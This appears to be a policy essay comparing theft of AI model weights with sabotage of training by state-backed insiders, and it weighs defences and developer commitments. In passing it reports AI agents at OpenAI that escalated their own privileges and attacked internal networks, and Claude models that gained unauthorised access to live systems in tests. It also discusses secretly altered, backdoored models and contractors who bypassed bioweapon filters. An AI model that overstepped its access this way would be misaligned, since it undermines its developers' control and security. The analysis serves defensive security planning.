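When an AI system takes over an employee's work, it can also take over their access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models with privileged access should count as an insider risk, because they can leak information or sabotage work as a disloyal employee can. They differ from human insiders in that nobody can bribe them or threaten their families. The memorandum covers models used by the US government and its contractors. Most of its evidence comes from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour,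 and it acknowledges that a model may not behave the same way in ordinary use.

Some evidence comes from outside such experiments. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents gave themselves greater privileges and attacked the company's internal networks more than once. The account comes from OpenAI. Independent evaluators who examined a related incident didn't assess this one because it fell outside the period their data covered. The incident shows that AI systems inside a developer can act against the developer's wishes, but it doesn't show that a foreign service could take control of them, since none appears to have been involved.

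Automating AI research gives a sponsor more reason to tamper with the systems that do the research and less reason to steal through people, provided the sponsor can reach those systems. A secretly altered model that did a developer's research could take the place of several recruited engineers, and its successors might inherit the alteration.

AI may also make it cheaper to break in from outside. Three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Claude Opus 5, a model anyone could pay to use, to enter OpenAI's internal systems and take over employees' accounts, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), a Russian-language news report. This took less than three days and cost under $3,000 in model fees. The researchers were working under a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed this one within 14 hours.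 The report doesn't say that they reached any weights.

On RAND's scale, that budget is typical of a single professional rather than a state. The researchers' skill was worth much more than their fees, and one successful attempt is little evidence of how often such attempts fail. But if intrusions become this cheap, a service will have less reason to spend years placing a person inside a developer, and will lose less when the developer discovers the operation. Cheap intrusion would help both thieves and saboteurs, but it would also weaken one of the main reasons for a service to avoid sabotage, which is the risk of losing access.

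### Nearness to decisive capability

A rival has less reason to wait if it expects the leader to soon gain an unbeatable advantage. As in the late case earlier, it then leans towards theft if it has enough chips to use a much better research model, and towards sabotage if it doesn't.

Faster research also leaves attackers less time to prepare. An intelligence service that needs several months to plan an operation may get only one or two chances before the race is over. It would therefore have to choose between theft and sabotage well in advance, and guess how fast research will be moving by the time the operation is ready.

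### Whether protecting weights diverts attackers

Better protection makes sabotage more attractive relative to theft, but an attacker who gives up on theft won't necessarily turn to sabotage. In the early case worked out for an intelligence service, theft is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 25%. If stronger protection reduces that chance to 20%, waiting becomes better than theft and remains much better than sabotage, so the agent keeps reporting.

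In the late case, by contrast, a rival that is far behind switches to sabotage when weights are better protected. With a 20% chance of success, theft scores 3.0 and sabotage 2.8. If protecting the weights halves theft's chance to 10%, its score falls to 1.0. Protection therefore diverts an attacker to sabotage only if sabotage was already better than doing nothing, which it probably isn't for most of a long race.

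A thief who couldn't get the weights would also usually try to steal a substitute before resorting to sabotage. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain protects its weights at the third level by the end of 2026 but its secrets only at the second. An intelligence service that couldn't copy the model could still collect the methods behind it and distil any models the developer released. An employee who wants a job elsewhere has even less reason to sabotage research, since nobody would pay for it.

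More worryingly, a developer may focus so much on protecting its weights that it neglects everything else. Outgoing traffic is fairly easy to restrict because a training cluster has little need to send out terabytes of data, but training needs so much incoming data that restricting it is harder. If a developer spends its whole security budget on preventing theft of the weights, a determined state may find it much easier to corrupt a model than to copy it, though it would still need a reason to do so.

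### Whether protection encourages a race

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about securing AI companies, argues that better protection could make things worse by encouraging competition. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, and only a group that thought advanced AI would be good for everyone would pay to do it. Whoever reached artificial general intelligence first could dominate everyone else if models were impossible to steal. Each improvement in security moves the world a little closer to that second case, which makes getting there first more valuable.

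The argument can be put in months. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and a thief needs two months to copy its model and set it up. If s is the chance of a successful theft, the time for which the leader can expect to have the new ability to itself is

expected time alone = 2s + 8(1 − s)

When s falls from 80% to 20%, the leader's expected time alone in front rises from 3.2 months to 6.8. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why protection could push a leader to race harder. The rival also has more to fear, so it may invest more or consider sabotage.

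The post raises a good objection. If poor security discouraged investment, investors should not be funding frontier AI now, since states can almost certainly steal it. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion when the post was written. One explanation is that theft reduces a developer's profit less than the argument assumes. A state can use a stolen model for hacking or research, but it would struggle to take over the developer's customers, for the reasons Banerjee gives.

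So the effect is probably small for companies, which already race with imperfect security, and larger for governments, which care more about who else has the model. Even for governments, protecting the weights wouldn't give the leader eight months alone if its methods continued to leak. Strict security also slows the developer down. Whether that outweighs the extra incentive to race depends on how much work the restrictions obstruct, and nobody has measured this well.

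The post leaves out misuse and acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries about it. A criminal group that steals a model isn't taking part in a race between countries, and its success wouldn't calm that race, so better protection against such groups is easy to defend. The argument about racing applies mainly to the last and most expensive security measures, which would stop the most capable states.

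### The forecast compared with late 2026

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading American developer's weights. Few cases of anyone stealing model weights are known, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The report covers Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, who asked five American developers for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights. Khanna warned that a single theft could wipe out the American lead over China. That is too strong unless China also has the chips to use the stolen model and American developers stop improving theirs.

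The forecast puts the theft in early 2027, so the lack of a theft in 2026 is not evidence against the forecast. A theft could also have happened without being confirmed. The ten people in Dean's smaller poll put the chance that the US government would discover a 2027 theft within a month at only 47%, which he then adjusted upwards for the scenario.

The Pravda network is the closest publicly known case to the minor data poisoning expected in 2026, but it is Russian rather than Chinese and doesn't seem meant to slow research.

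An incident at Anthropic shows that people can gain access to a restricted model without taking its weights. A few contractors exploited a flaw to reach several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, they could have used Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed the access within 90 minutes. For a spy who wanted answers from the model, weeks of unfiltered use might have been nearly as good as a copy and far less conspicuous. But Anthropic could cut off that access, which it couldn't do to someone who held the weights.

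### What developers promise about insiders

Anthropic's commitments are the easiest to follow because it publishes a record of changes to its policy. In May 2025 it adopted stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for its new model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aims as making the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and keeping outsiders from obtaining its weights. Neither aim is to protect a training run from sabotage.

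That same month, Anthropic narrowed its promise about protecting weights. Its security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access, and these are the people best placed to copy a model. Readers have disagreed about whether the exclusion also covers staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models.

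Anthropic's 2025 promise therefore did not cover the engineer with a foreign sponsor. The company may still have had defences against such a person, but it promised protection only from attackers it felt able to stop, and a promise to stop a state's best agents would have been hard to keep. To reach the third level on Dean's scale, a developer must be able to withstand insiders who have far fewer means than a state's agent. Anthropic's promise fell short of that, which is consistent with Dean's guess that weak protection against insiders was keeping leading start-ups at the second level. He expected OpenBrain to reach the third by December 2026.

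Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The version in force since 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review, and its notes on the AI safety levels are now in an appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's February post introducing the rewrite, cites RAND's view that robust protection of weights against states is not currently possible and would need help from the national security agencies. Most of the Berkeley participants had a similar view of SL5.

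Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company then cut the number of people and systems with permanent access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and expanded monitoring, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported. The August commentary by rud.is notes that one kind of monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

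Anthropic made these changes because of AI agents, but most of them would also hinder a human thief. Dean expected American developers to tighten security in 2026 because their models were becoming more capable and their lead over China mattered more. He expected a Chinese theft to prompt the next step in 2027. Anthropic also had reason to act before any known theft because its own models had misbehaved, and its early action might make the theft Dean forecast harder.

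Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists thought many other developers still had security closer to that of a university or start-up than to what nationally sensitive technology needs. They blamed incentives, since a company pays the full cost of better security while much of the benefit goes to others.

Two U.S. senators have asked AI companies for firmer information. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces a letter that Banks and Senator Chuck Grassley sent to nine companies in April. They asked whether each company could protect its weights and other secrets from China, how many people had privileged access to the weights, how it vetted and monitored those people, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. No company appears to have published its answers,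 some of which would be useful to a spy. But even approximate numbers would help check Dean's assumption that 2,000 people at a leading developer have access to its newest secrets.

Nearly all of the senators' questions were about information leaving the company. They also asked about models that act against their operators' intentions, but they did not ask how a company would notice that an employee had tampered with a training run.

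### Defences against theft, sabotage or both

Developers can choose measures that don't leave sabotage as the easier option. The table sorts some common measures by how they would affect weight theft and sabotage.

| Defence | Against theft of weights | Against sabotage and subversion |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting outgoing data | Strong | Weak |
| Marking weights so that a stolen copy is traceable | Helps only after the theft | None |
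| Giving fewer people access to weights | Strong | Partial, because others can still change data or code |
| Vetting and supporting staff | Useful | Useful |
| Monitoring staff and AI agents | Useful | Useful, if it covers changes as well as copying |
| Requiring a second person's approval | Useful | Useful, if that person understands the change |
| Keeping protected checkpoints | None | Shortens delays |
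| Keeping tamper-proof records of data and code | Little | Helps to find what changed and who changed it |
| Testing models for hidden behaviour | None | Useful against subversion |

Brown and colleagues found that marking weights was cheap and fairly robust, and preferred it to the other defences they tested. A mark could help a developer prove that a competitor was running its model, so it might deter a company that has to sell its services openly. It would do little to deter an intelligence service that runs the model in secret.

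Checkpoints help against sabotage but are worth stealing, so a developer that saves more of them also has to guard them. Dividing research among small teams limits how much any one person can leak, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who understand a given piece of code and can notice that somebody has altered it.

Measures aimed at people cover the widest range of threats. Vetting, fair treatment and requiring a second person's approval work against both an ambitious employee who wants to take files to a start-up and one with a grudge over computing power. They do less against a well-trained agent who passes every check and has no visible quarrel with anyone. For that threat, a developer has to rely more on records that one person can't alter and on noticing unusual changes early, because sabotage discovered early causes only a few days' delay, even if the agent spent years preparing it.
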